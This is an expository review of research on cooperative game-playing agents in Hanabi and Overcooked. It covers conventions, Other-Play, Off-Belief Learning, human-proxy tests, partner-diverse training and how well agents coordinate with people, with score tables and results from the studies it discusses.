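BAD's most obvious convention is to play the newest card after a partner hints red or yellow, whatever colour that card is. Foerster and colleagues found that this happened in more than 80% of cases. The convention is efficient because players generally know least about the card they have just drawn, and one hint token is enough to get it played. White and blue hints led the partner to discard the newest card more than a quarter of the time.

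David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied some of the games and found further conventions. A green hint that doesn't touch the newest card seems to mean that this card is dangerous to discard, and perhaps that it is a 5. The players give such warnings so reliably that the partner can infer from almost any other action that the newest card is neither a 5 nor the last copy of something useful. Both players know that this inference fails when the partner has an obviously safe card to discard instead. Wu thought the conventions "really quite beautiful" in the early game and most of them understandable to a person. The endgame was weaker. In one game, a player who could have played a card gave a misleading hint instead, and the partner then discarded a useful 4.

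The choice of red and yellow to mean "play" is arbitrary. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours for this purpose, but any two would work, like the levers with equal rewards in the Other-Play game.

Someone who had read only the rule of thumb about red and yellow would wrongly predict the next move in up to a fifth of cases. The players don't have this problem because they don't use the rule. Each has a copy of the policy that produced the hint and can check what that policy would have done with any other hand.

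### A partner whose policy is already known

Foerster and colleagues explicitly assume that the policies "are known to all agents". BAD therefore infers what its partner knows but not who its partner is, since there is only one possibility.

The inference requires this assumption, as Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) prove for a simplified three-player position in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*. Anna sees that Beth holds a 1 and Carl holds a 2. She tells Carl about his 2, hoping Beth will realize that she must have the 1 that has to be played before it. Beth can deduce this if she knows Anna's strategy. Otherwise, the hint leaves her as uncertain as before, since for all she knows Anna would have given it anyway. Anna can count on the move working only if she knows that Beth knows her strategy.

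SmartBot also assumes that its partners play as it does. Bard and colleagues report that with other partners it can fall into "false or impossible beliefs", such as concluding that a card in its hand cannot be any card in the deck. An impossible belief shows that something has gone wrong, but a false belief that is still possible does not. For example, if a partner hints red simply because a card is red, BAD will take this as an instruction to play its newest card and may lose a life.

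Suppose a hidden card is equally likely to be A or B. The usual convention is to signal A with action 1 and B with action 2. Your partner follows this convention with probability 0.8 and otherwise does the opposite. If you see action 1, Bayes' rule justifies raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, as in the earlier example with two types of teammate.

An agent that assumes the convention holds will be certain that the card is A, and it will be wrong one time in five. Suppose acting on A earns 1 point if the card is A and loses 5 if it is B. Acting then loses 0.2 points on average. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.8 expects this loss and doesn't act, while the agent that is certain expects to gain 1 point and acts.

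Switching between conventions does no harm when both players know which one applies. BAD's players switch constantly in training, but both use a shared seed to determine the current rule. The agent in the example is worse off because it doesn't know when its partner has switched.

### Learning which convention a partner uses

The figure of 0.8 could describe one partner who switches at random on every turn, or a population in which four people out of five always follow the convention and the fifth always reverses it. In both cases, the right belief about a stranger's first signal is 0.8. If partners are consistent, you can learn which convention yours uses from a single revealed card and read every later signal correctly. Over ten cards you would average 9.8 correct readings, against 8 if you always assumed the usual convention. If your partner switches at random, you can't average more than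 8, however much experience you have with them.

To do this, an agent needs a joint belief about the hidden fact f and the partner's type k:

P(f, k | u) ∝ P(u | f, k) × P(f) × P(k)

BAD has only one possible partner type, k. PLASTIC has several, but the state of its games is visible, so it has no hidden features, f, to infer. ATPO treats both the partner type and the hidden features as uncertain, though only in small games.

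Another approach is to learn beliefs from many partners. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) describes Hanabi belief models that were trained on games by six or twelve different policies, then tested on policies they had never seen. If four-fifths of the training partners followed one convention and the rest reversed it, such a model should learn to assign a probability of 0.8 to the majority's meaning, where BAD would assign 1. This applies population-robust training to interpretation, and it gives reasonable confidence about a stranger without a model of that stranger.

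To learn whether a partner follows the convention or reverses it, you have to find out what the card was. A and B are equally common, so both kinds of partner use action 1 half the time. If the card is never revealed, you can't tell them apart, however many signals you watch.

### Reading a user's actions

An assistant is often in this position. A user who replies "fine" to a draft may be pleased with it, or may have given up on getting a better one. Suppose four-fifths of users say "fine" when they are satisfied and something else when they aren't, while the rest do the opposite, and that drafts satisfy people half the time. The assistant should then be 80% confident that the user is pleased. To do better it needs a user model, and to build one it needs the equivalent of turning the card over. The user might send the draft unchanged, or rewrite it from scratch, or answer a direct question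 about what was wrong. Simply recording that this person says "fine" a lot would teach it nothing. (If the assistant knew that most of its drafts were good, frequent "fine"s would be some evidence that the user means it.)

Unlike BAD's partner, users usually haven't agreed to signal anything. Someone who looks at three hotels without a pool may just be looking at hotels. A system that assumed they chose those hotels to convey their taste would conclude that they didn't want a pool, just as BAD's players conclude that a card is safe when no one warns them about it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) considers a robot that learns a person's goal from their behaviour, and proves that mistaking someone who is simply pursuing the goal for someone who is teaching it is worse than the reverse.

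The proof starts with a person who is simply pursuing the goal. A robot that takes this person's actions literally does at least as well as one that looks for hidden lessons, because the literal reading is correct. If the person then starts teaching, and chooses actions to suit a literal robot, the result can't get worse. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a lesson-seeking robot with someone who isn't teaching. Real people may teach less skilfully than the proof assumes. But the result still gives an assistant that doesn't yet know how a user communicates a reason to take the user's actions at face value, and to read more into them only once later events have confirmed what the user meant.

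## Playing Hanabi with strangers and with people

BAD's players can rely on their conventions because each knows the other's policy. Agents that trained apart don't, and they score far lower together. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a successor to BAD, averages 23.97 points out of 25 with a copy of itself. In the paper that introduced Other-Play, Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents separately, using four slightly different network designs. When paired with each other, these agents averaged 2.52 points.

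The agents had learned conflicting conventions. In one pairing, an agent would name a certain colour to tell its partner to discard their first card, but the partner would take this as an instruction to play their second.

### Training with shuffled colours

Other-Play is designed to find solutions like the 0.9 lever in the lever game, which two strangers can both choose without agreeing on it first. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest value of

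E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from all those that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, the nine 1-point levers can swap names with each other but not with the 0.9 lever. An agent whose policy is "choose lever 3" therefore meets a partner who is equally likely to choose any of the nine, while an agent that chooses the 0.9 lever always meets a partner who does the same.

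Hanabi's colours can swap names in this way, but its ranks can't, because every pile runs from 1 to 5. In each training game, Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a card that is red to one may be blue to the other. This makes a convention like BAD's "red means play your newest card" useless. Conventions about ranks still work, and Other-Play agents usually point out a playable card by naming its rank.

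| Training method | With a copy of itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. By itself, it helped agents play with strangers more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it helps by encouraging agents to act on the literal information. Neither method noticeably lowered the score with a familiar partner.

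Shuffling the colours does not remove conventions that treat all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which a partner from another training run would have no reason to expect.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot, keeping their points if they ran out of lives. They ran out of lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The self-play bot did badly with people even though it scored 20.99 with separately trained bots that shared its network design, much better than the SAD agents' average of 2.52.

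### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. *Off-Belief Learning* avoids both problems by controlling what an agent may infer from its partner's moves. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a small game in which Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob can also quit, which earns half a point.

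Pairs trained by self-play agree on what the light means and score 10 points. When Alice and Bob come from different training runs, they agree about half the time and average about zero. An agent trained to cooperate with a random partner quits, because a random Bob would ignore what he saw. An agent trained with Off-Belief Learning removes the barrier and scores 5, even with a separately trained partner.

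It does this by making different assumptions about the past and the future. The level 1 agent chooses its moves as if every past move had been random, but expects everyone to follow its own policy from now on. Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, while Alice can count on him to use what he sees. For each possible move a, the agent calculates

Q(a) = Σ B₀(s) × V₁(s, a)

Here s is a deal of the hidden cards, B₀(s) is the probability of that deal if all past moves were random, and V₁(s, a) is the expected score if the agent makes move a and everyone follows the level 1 policy afterwards. Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, each assumption about past moves leads to exactly one policy. Two builders who both assume random past moves should therefore arrive at the same agent without consulting each other. In Hanabi, level 1 agents from separate training runs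 scored almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

A level 2 player makes the same calculation but assumes that a level 1 player made the past moves. A level 1 player uses hint tokens to share useful facts, so a level 2 player treats a hint as evidence that the card matters. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 player infers that the partner can probably see a reason not to make it. A level 3 player interprets its partner's moves as those of a level 2 player, and so on.

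The next table shows how well these agents play with partners they have not trained with. Rank Bot tends to signal playable cards by rank, and Color Bot by colour. Clone Bot is a human proxy that imitates games recorded online.

| Agent | Itself | Separate copy | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
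| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is misleading, since Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent too. With Color Bot, which uses a different but equally reasonable convention, Other-Play scored only 4.05.

Level 2 did better than level 1 with every partner. This qualifies the earlier advice to take a new user's actions at face value. That advice was for people who may not be trying to communicate, whereas a Hanabi hint is always a message and always uses up a token. It is reasonable to assume that even a stranger had a purpose in giving it. Reading more into a hint doesn't always help, though, and the score with Rank Bot dropped between levels 2 and 4.

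A related method trains a chain of agents, each as the best response to the one below, starting from a player that moves at random. The Other-Play paper reported that this failed in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) traced the failure to training one level at a time, which lets each agent adapt too closely to a fixed partner. Cui and colleagues instead trained all the levels at once, along with a final agent that learned to play with the whole chain. This is a form of population-robust training, and they suggest that the final agent can adjust to its partner during a game.

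### What people think of these partners

A good score doesn't guarantee that people will like an agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, the hand-coded bot that assumes its partners play as it does. Participants didn't know which bot was which.

The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it played better. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three scored far more in total with it than with SmartBot (in one case 70 against 35). Each still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

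The 19 most experienced players were especially negative about Other-Play, while experience made little difference to opinions of SmartBot. Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play is designed for partners that were also built to play with strangers. Human players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards, so experts have expectations that Other-Play doesn't meet. After it ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, another participant thought that SmartBot was dumb but workable, and that Other-Play knew the rules but didn't play like a member of a team.

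A larger experiment had more mixed results. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents and rate them as teammates. Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike learned agents as such. SmartBot and Other-Play were rated about equally. Siu and colleagues consider this broadly in line with the 2021 result, but the 2021 experiment found a clear preference for SmartBot. Experience may explain the difference, since the less experienced players in 2021 also rated the two bots similarly.

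With a randomly moving agent excluded, a person's score with an agent correlated at only 0.20 with their rating of it. An agent's average score with a range of other AI agents had essentially no correlation with its rating (0.05). The best predictor of ratings was a measure of how closely the two players' moves depended on each other, with a correlation of 0.33.

People also reacted strongly to obvious blunders. They could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after the AI played a card, 43% were for cards already known to be unplayable. The paper also estimates that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often lowers an agent's rating by 9 points out of 35. This is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one did this more than 0.5% of the time. There were also few agents, and they differed in many other ways,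 so it is hard to tell which behaviour people were responding to.

### Testing with human proxies

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025) therefore built human proxies and let other researchers test agents with them online. To build the proxies, they started with 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players followed the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies.

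First they trained a network to predict each player's next move. An imitator like this copes badly with positions that are rare in the recordings, and depending on the version, it scored zero in 11% or 18% of games with a copy of itself. They then improved it through self-play, while penalising it for drifting away from human habits. The training minimises

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D

where D measures how far the proxy's move probabilities are from the imitator's, and λ sets how much that matters. The resulting proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. Given a position from a recorded game, they chose the same move as the human 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitators.

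Challenge entrants may use 1,858 of the two-player games, and each agent gets one test of 1,000 games. The table also includes two results that Dizdarević and colleagues obtained with the full set of recordings.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
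| Imitator | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to an imitator | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| The proxies themselves | 101,096 | 22.76 |

Other-Play's median score was 19, far above its average, because some games went well and others ended in zero. An agent trained with a varied population of self-play partners averaged 14.01, about the same as Other-Play's average.

An agent that modelled people from 1,858 human games scored lower than one that used no human games and reasoned from the rules alone. With about 100,000 games, it scored a point and a half higher. The second comparison favours the agent that modelled people, because it learned from the same recordings as the proxies standing in for human players. Dizdarević and colleagues had also not yet tested the proxies with real people, a step they call the ultimate validation.

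None of these agents has a user model. The imitator represents a whole community of players, and the agent trained to play with it learns that community's conventions but follows the same generic policy with everyone.

### The convention gap

How much do people's conventions contribute? Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, approach this by comparing how often people's plays fail with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they literally say:

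convention gap = average predicted failure − actual failure rate

Suppose hints have told you that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3, so you can play the card only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. After you subtract the copies you can see elsewhere, eight possible cards remain:

- two blue 4s
- one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5
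- one each of the blue 2 and 5

Only three of the eight would succeed, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people who played such cards failed 10% of the time, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates for those plays would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown them. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

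They then applied the measure to games between people on hanab.live, to recordings from a 2017 experiment in which people played with three AI agents, and to simulated games between simple rule-based programs.

| Whose plays | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
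| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The AI pairs had almost no gap largely because they took so few risks. About 82% of their plays were cards certain to succeed, where the gap must be zero. More capable agents can have a large gap. When Off-Belief agents were paired with copies of themselves, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, while failures fell from 6.3% to 2.4%.

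The three AI partners differ in how they choose and interpret hints. Outer tells the person something they don't yet know about a card, giving priority to playable cards. Intentional decides what the person should do, then picks the hint most likely to make them do it. Full chooses hints in the same way and also interprets the person's hints as instructions to play or discard.

Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other agents' hints did, but when people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, they failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for Full and Intentional. A hint that conveys more facts can evidently help someone less if they expect it to mean "play this". The experiment assigned partners at random for each game, and the difference from Outer held among people who had played with more than one agent. Two participants made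 over half of the human plays, but giving every participant equal weight reduced the overall gap only from 16.4 to 14.6 points.

People's riskiest plays were cards that no hint had pointed to. When two people played together, these plays failed 22% of the time, compared with a predicted 69%. When people played with an AI partner, these plays failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. People playing with an AI may have been reading signals that it wasn't sending.

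Fukushima and colleagues caution that a positive gap doesn't prove the players share a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one. In a simulation, a program that always played the card it had just been told about reached 15.5 points with such a partner. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 points and failed 15% of the time, while Intentional and Outer had no gap and hardly ever failed, because they played almost nothing but cards that were certain to be playable. The comparison between people and AI partners is also uncertain, because the games came from different websites and different kinds of player. Players on hanab.live probably use conventions more than most, and may have exchanged information outside the game.

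### What an agent loses by avoiding conventions

The comparison with BAD suggested that an agent loses about three points by ignoring implied meaning. Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning scores higher than level 1 by roughly the same amount, whether each plays with a copy of itself or with Clone Bot. Level 4 earns those points without learning any particular group's conventions, because it only has to assume that its partner is sensible and trying to help.

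The benefit of a group's own conventions is harder to measure. The best estimate here is 1.5 points, the gap between level 4 and the agent trained on all the hanab.live games. That gap may matter more than its size suggests, because points near the maximum are the hardest to win. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which describes an agent built from human data and tested with expert players, reports that learning to score 21 instead of 20 takes about as much training as reaching 20 from scratch, and that experienced players care especially about perfect games.

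The score also doesn't measure the burden on the human player, who has to give up familiar signals and work out what the agent will respond to. Experts have the most to give up, which fits their dislike of Other-Play in 2021.

An agent that uses conventions risks the same misunderstandings as BAD would with an unfamiliar partner, such as a beginner who has never heard of the H-group conventions. The unhinted cards that people played with AI partners suggest how damaging such mistakes can be. A convention is therefore worth using only if the partner is likely to share it, which depends on who the partner is.

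An agent could start with something like level 4 and adopt a partner's conventions as it recognised them, much as PLASTIC recognises a team. Hu and colleagues say that Off-Belief Learning doesn't capture people's ability to form conventions during a game. In the 2021 experiment, neither bot changed its policy between games, but scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, probably because the participants were learning.

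## Overcooked with human models and with varied training partners

In Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, both cooks can see everything. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way, whereas strangers struggle at Hanabi because so much depends on what a hint means. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked to test whether an agent works better with people after training with a model of how people play.

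Two cooks share a kitchen on a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a standard game lasts 400 steps.

Carroll and colleagues' five kitchens have become the usual test. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where they must move in compatible directions. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is closer to the onions and the other to the serving counter. Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so they have to pass ingredients and dishes across a counter. Counter Circuit is a larger loop where handing onions across the middle is quicker than carrying them around.

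### Learning from a few recorded games

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the games at random into two halves and trained an imitator on each half to predict what a person would do in a given position. One imitator became a training partner, and the other was the human proxy for the tests, so no agent had trained with it beforehand. Each imitator learned from only six to nine games, although the recordings were about three times as long as a standard game and included both players' moves.

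The human-aware agent learned by trial and error with the first imitator. In most kitchens it started with self-play and gradually switched to the imitator, because agents that began with a competent imitator tended to leave all the cooking to their partner. For comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained other agents through self-play, or in groups of three that practised with one another.

These other agents did very well with their training partners, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even an imitation agent. The human-aware agent did better, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots. If the partner filled the other one, they kept waiting for a soup that did not come. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and kept colliding with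 people until those people gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and tended to adapt to its partner's route when it was carrying onions.

Like the Hanabi agents trained with an imitator, this agent learns what people generally do and has no user model, so it follows the same policy with a beginner as with an expert. It adapts to someone's route by responding to where they are in the kitchen, and it stores nothing about them.

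The advantage was smaller with real people. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The human-aware agent beat both others in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better one in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant, but only after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games. Some of these were incomplete, and in others people got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

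Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to take the same path to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to move, which the proxy couldn't learn to do. The human-aware agent couldn't take advantage of people's ability to learn either, because it had trained with an imitator that never changed.

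### The harm done by a wrong human model

In a competitive game, it is fairly safe to assume the other player is perfect. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it expects 8 points with a perfect partner but gets only 1 when the partner errs. An agent trained by self-play in effect has a wrong model of people, because it relies on its partner to play exactly as it does.

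A model learned from people can also hurt performance. Carroll and colleagues tested this with planners, which calculate a sequence of moves instead of learning by trial and error. The first planner assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan, and it replanned after every move. It did very well with a copy of itself but badly with the human proxy, largely because the proxy moved much more slowly than the plan required. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did better. But when a planner used the other imitator as its model and played with the proxy, the two often got stuck for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

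The trouble came from how the planner used the model, which wasn't wildly wrong. Both imitators were trained on random halves of the same recordings, and Carroll and colleagues think the model was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. But to keep the calculation manageable, the planner treated the model's most likely move as certain, and the proxy always made its own most likely move. Suppose the planner predicts that its partner will step out of a doorway, so it waits. The partner stays where it is, so nothing has changed, and the planner makes the same prediction and waits again until time runs out.

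The human-aware agent had trained with the same imperfect imitator and still benefited. Its training partner's moves were partly random, so it had probably practised recovering from unexpected ones. An inaccurate model can evidently help an agent that uses it as a rough guide, but it can ruin the performance of one that takes it as fact. The planning tests covered only two kitchens, and less rigid planners might get stuck less often.

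Carroll and colleagues considered whether the human-aware agent succeeded only because the imitator's erratic play exposed it to more situations, rather than because the imitator resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in groups hadn't solved the problem. But those groups had only three members, all with the same network design.

### Varied partners instead of human data

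Training with a more varied group worked well. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a form of population-robust training. The method first trains several self-play agents from different random starting points, so that they develop different habits. It also keeps copies of each agent from earlier in training, which play like beginners or like slow but competent cooks. A new agent then learns the best response to the whole collection.

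People scored higher with this agent than with agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with an imitator of human play, and they strongly preferred it to all three. So an agent doesn't need human data to work well with people, at least in this game. A model based on a few recordings may even be worse than no model, as it was in Hanabi.

The training partners still have to cover the conventions that people use. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which looks for training partners that play well with themselves but badly with the partners it already has. A partner could do this by recognizing strangers and sabotaging the game, so CoMeDi also trains it to play well from positions a stranger helped create. In a study with people, CoMeDi was the only agent that beat people's average score with an expert human partner. People followed several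 conventions, and the one equivalent to ordinary self-play worked well in only half of the situations where conventions differed.

Human data helped again in GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024). GAMMA trains a generative model that summarizes a partner's way of playing as a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a partner. New lists produce new partners, so the agent can practise with far more partners than anyone has recorded. The model can learn from simulated partners or from people, and both versions improved results with real people. A small amount of human data can also steer the model towards partners who play like people. This makes better use of scarce recordings than Carroll and colleagues' single imitator because it represents a range of people. The numbers resemble a user model, but GAMMA uses them only to create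 training partners, and the finished agent doesn't receive them when it meets someone new.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) vary their training partners by penalising them for getting close to particular states of the game. If a partner has to avoid a certain corridor, for example, it finds another way to deliver the soup. A single policy then trains with these partners and with copies of itself. The table shows average scores in two kitchens. "Strangers" are agents from separate training runs of the same method.

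| Training method | Counter Circuit, with itself | Counter Circuit, with strangers | Coordination Ring, with itself | Coordination Ring, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| GAMMA | 66 | 74 | 143 | 142 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA play about as well with strangers as with copies of themselves, but they score much lower than self-play agents do with their own copies. State blocking shows that a generic policy can avoid this drop in score. The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned it separately for each environment.

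The agent also learns to predict its partner's actions. In Counter Circuit, removing prediction lowered the score with unfamiliar partners from 168 to 142, while removing the state-blocked partners lowered it to 38. Variety in training therefore mattered far more than prediction. When 40 people played 60-second games with the agents, the full method scored highest in all five kitchens, had the fewest collisions per delivery and received the best ratings for smooth coordination.

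### Why a single policy settles on an average

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a policy trained with many partners often learns a fixed compromise, though it could in principle learn to recognize each partner and adapt. They illustrate this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point if he guesses the number correctly, loses a point if he guesses wrong, and scores nothing if he passes. He then sees the number. Bob can be paired with different Alices, each with her own code, which she keeps throughout the game.

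Suppose all 24 possible codes are equally common. If Bob ignores the earlier rounds, he guesses correctly one time in four and loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass and score zero. If he remembers them, he earns nothing on average the first time he sees each of three signals, then works out the fourth by elimination. He averages about 13 points out of 16.

Each Bob follows a single policy, so the difficulty is learning the better one. Early in training, Bob can't yet use what he has seen, so guessing loses points and he learns to pass. Once he passes every time, remembering Alice's code brings no reward, because he never acts on it. In a kitchen, the equivalent might be a cook who always fetches onions, which usually helps a little but often isn't the most useful thing to do.

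When there were few training partners in Ni and colleagues' experiment, the single policy kept up with a method that selects specialists, but it fell behind as the number of partners grew. This is a problem for population-robust training, because training with varied partners prepares an agent for strangers but also makes it harder for the agent to learn how to treat each one differently.

### Choosing a specialist for each partner

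Ni and colleagues' solution is Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS). Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe or intend, though TBS infers only which action the partner intends to take next. It starts with ten simulated pairs of cooks, trained with different random bonuses for actions such as picking up plates, so that their habits differ. It measures the similarity of pairs A and B by swapping their members:

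s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

J(A, B) is the score when the first cook from A plays with the second cook from B. If each original pair scores 200 and the mixed pairs score 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400, or 0.7. TBS puts similar pairs in the same group and trains a specialist policy for each group. One kitchen had three groups.

To choose between specialists during a game, TBS uses networks that predict the partner's next significant action, such as taking an onion from a particular pile. One network is trained on each group, and a general network is trained on all of them. TBS starts with a random specialist, then at every step selects the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's. PLASTIC instead compares each type's predictions with what the teammate actually did.

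Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven kitchens with ten new simulated partners. On average it scored higher than the single best response. It matched or beat that policy in six kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. The upper limit was an oracle agent that had trained with the same partner it was playing with.

TBS also had a higher average score than a method that chooses specialists by Bayesian updating, even though the Bayesian method matched the oracle's moves more often. Perhaps a few moves matter much more than the rest. In Counter Circuit, Ni and colleagues varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75. More partners helped both TBS and the single policy, but helped TBS more.

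This is good evidence that selecting a specialist can beat a compromise. However, the paper lists one training budget for best-response agents, so the three specialists together may have had three times as much training as the single policy. The new partners also came from the same training process as the old ones, and none was human.

Their habits were also fixed, which may explain why TBS did better when it used the whole game instead of only the last few steps. People change as they learn, and an agent that weights all their past actions equally may be slow to detect the change.

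### Predicting the partner's next move

An agent can also adapt without sorting partners into groups. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had the language model GPT-4o write a policy called Co-π-tree as if-then rules. Some rules predict what the partner will do next, and others use that prediction to choose the agent's action. For instance, if the partner has just put an onion in a pot and has empty hands, an early version predicts that they will fetch another onion.

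GPT-4o revises the rules over ten rounds of practice with one simulated partner. After each round, it identifies a rule that caused problems and suggests a change. The system keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one. The finished policy runs as ordinary code and doesn't call the language model during play.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full policy with two variants, using simulated partners it had not practised with. Averaged over the five kitchens and both positions, the full version scored 154 points and a version without prediction scored 145. The other variant scored 155. GPT-4o considered the partner's behaviour when writing its rules, but the agent ignored the predictions during play. With these partners, the benefit seems to have come from thinking about partners in general when designing the policy.

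The results were different with human partners. Twenty university volunteers, nearly all new to Overcooked, played after at least five practice rounds. The full version had the highest average in every kitchen, and most of its advantages were statistically significant. The version that ignored its predictions came second, and the version that made none came third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using predictions may be less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret, which could explain why it helped with people but not with the simulated partners.

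The Forced Coordination kitchen shows the danger of learning from only one partner. Revising the rules through practice raised scores by 12 to 19 points in the other four kitchens, but in Forced Coordination it made no difference in one position and lowered the score by about 4 points in the other. The policy could pick up habits from its practice partner that didn't suit the next one, such as when to leave an onion on the counter. This is a milder version of the planner's problem, since every move was legal and made sense with a different partner.

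Co-π-tree's predictions are also only partly personal. They depend on the current state of the kitchen and the partner's most recent actions, so two people who match on both get the same prediction, even if one of them has done something else every time before.

### Varying the kitchens as well

A different team with similar names, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), varied both partners and kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains a collection of partners, including early and half-trained copies as in Fictitious Co-Play, across many computer-generated kitchens. One agent then learns to work with all of them in many kitchens. It also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner.

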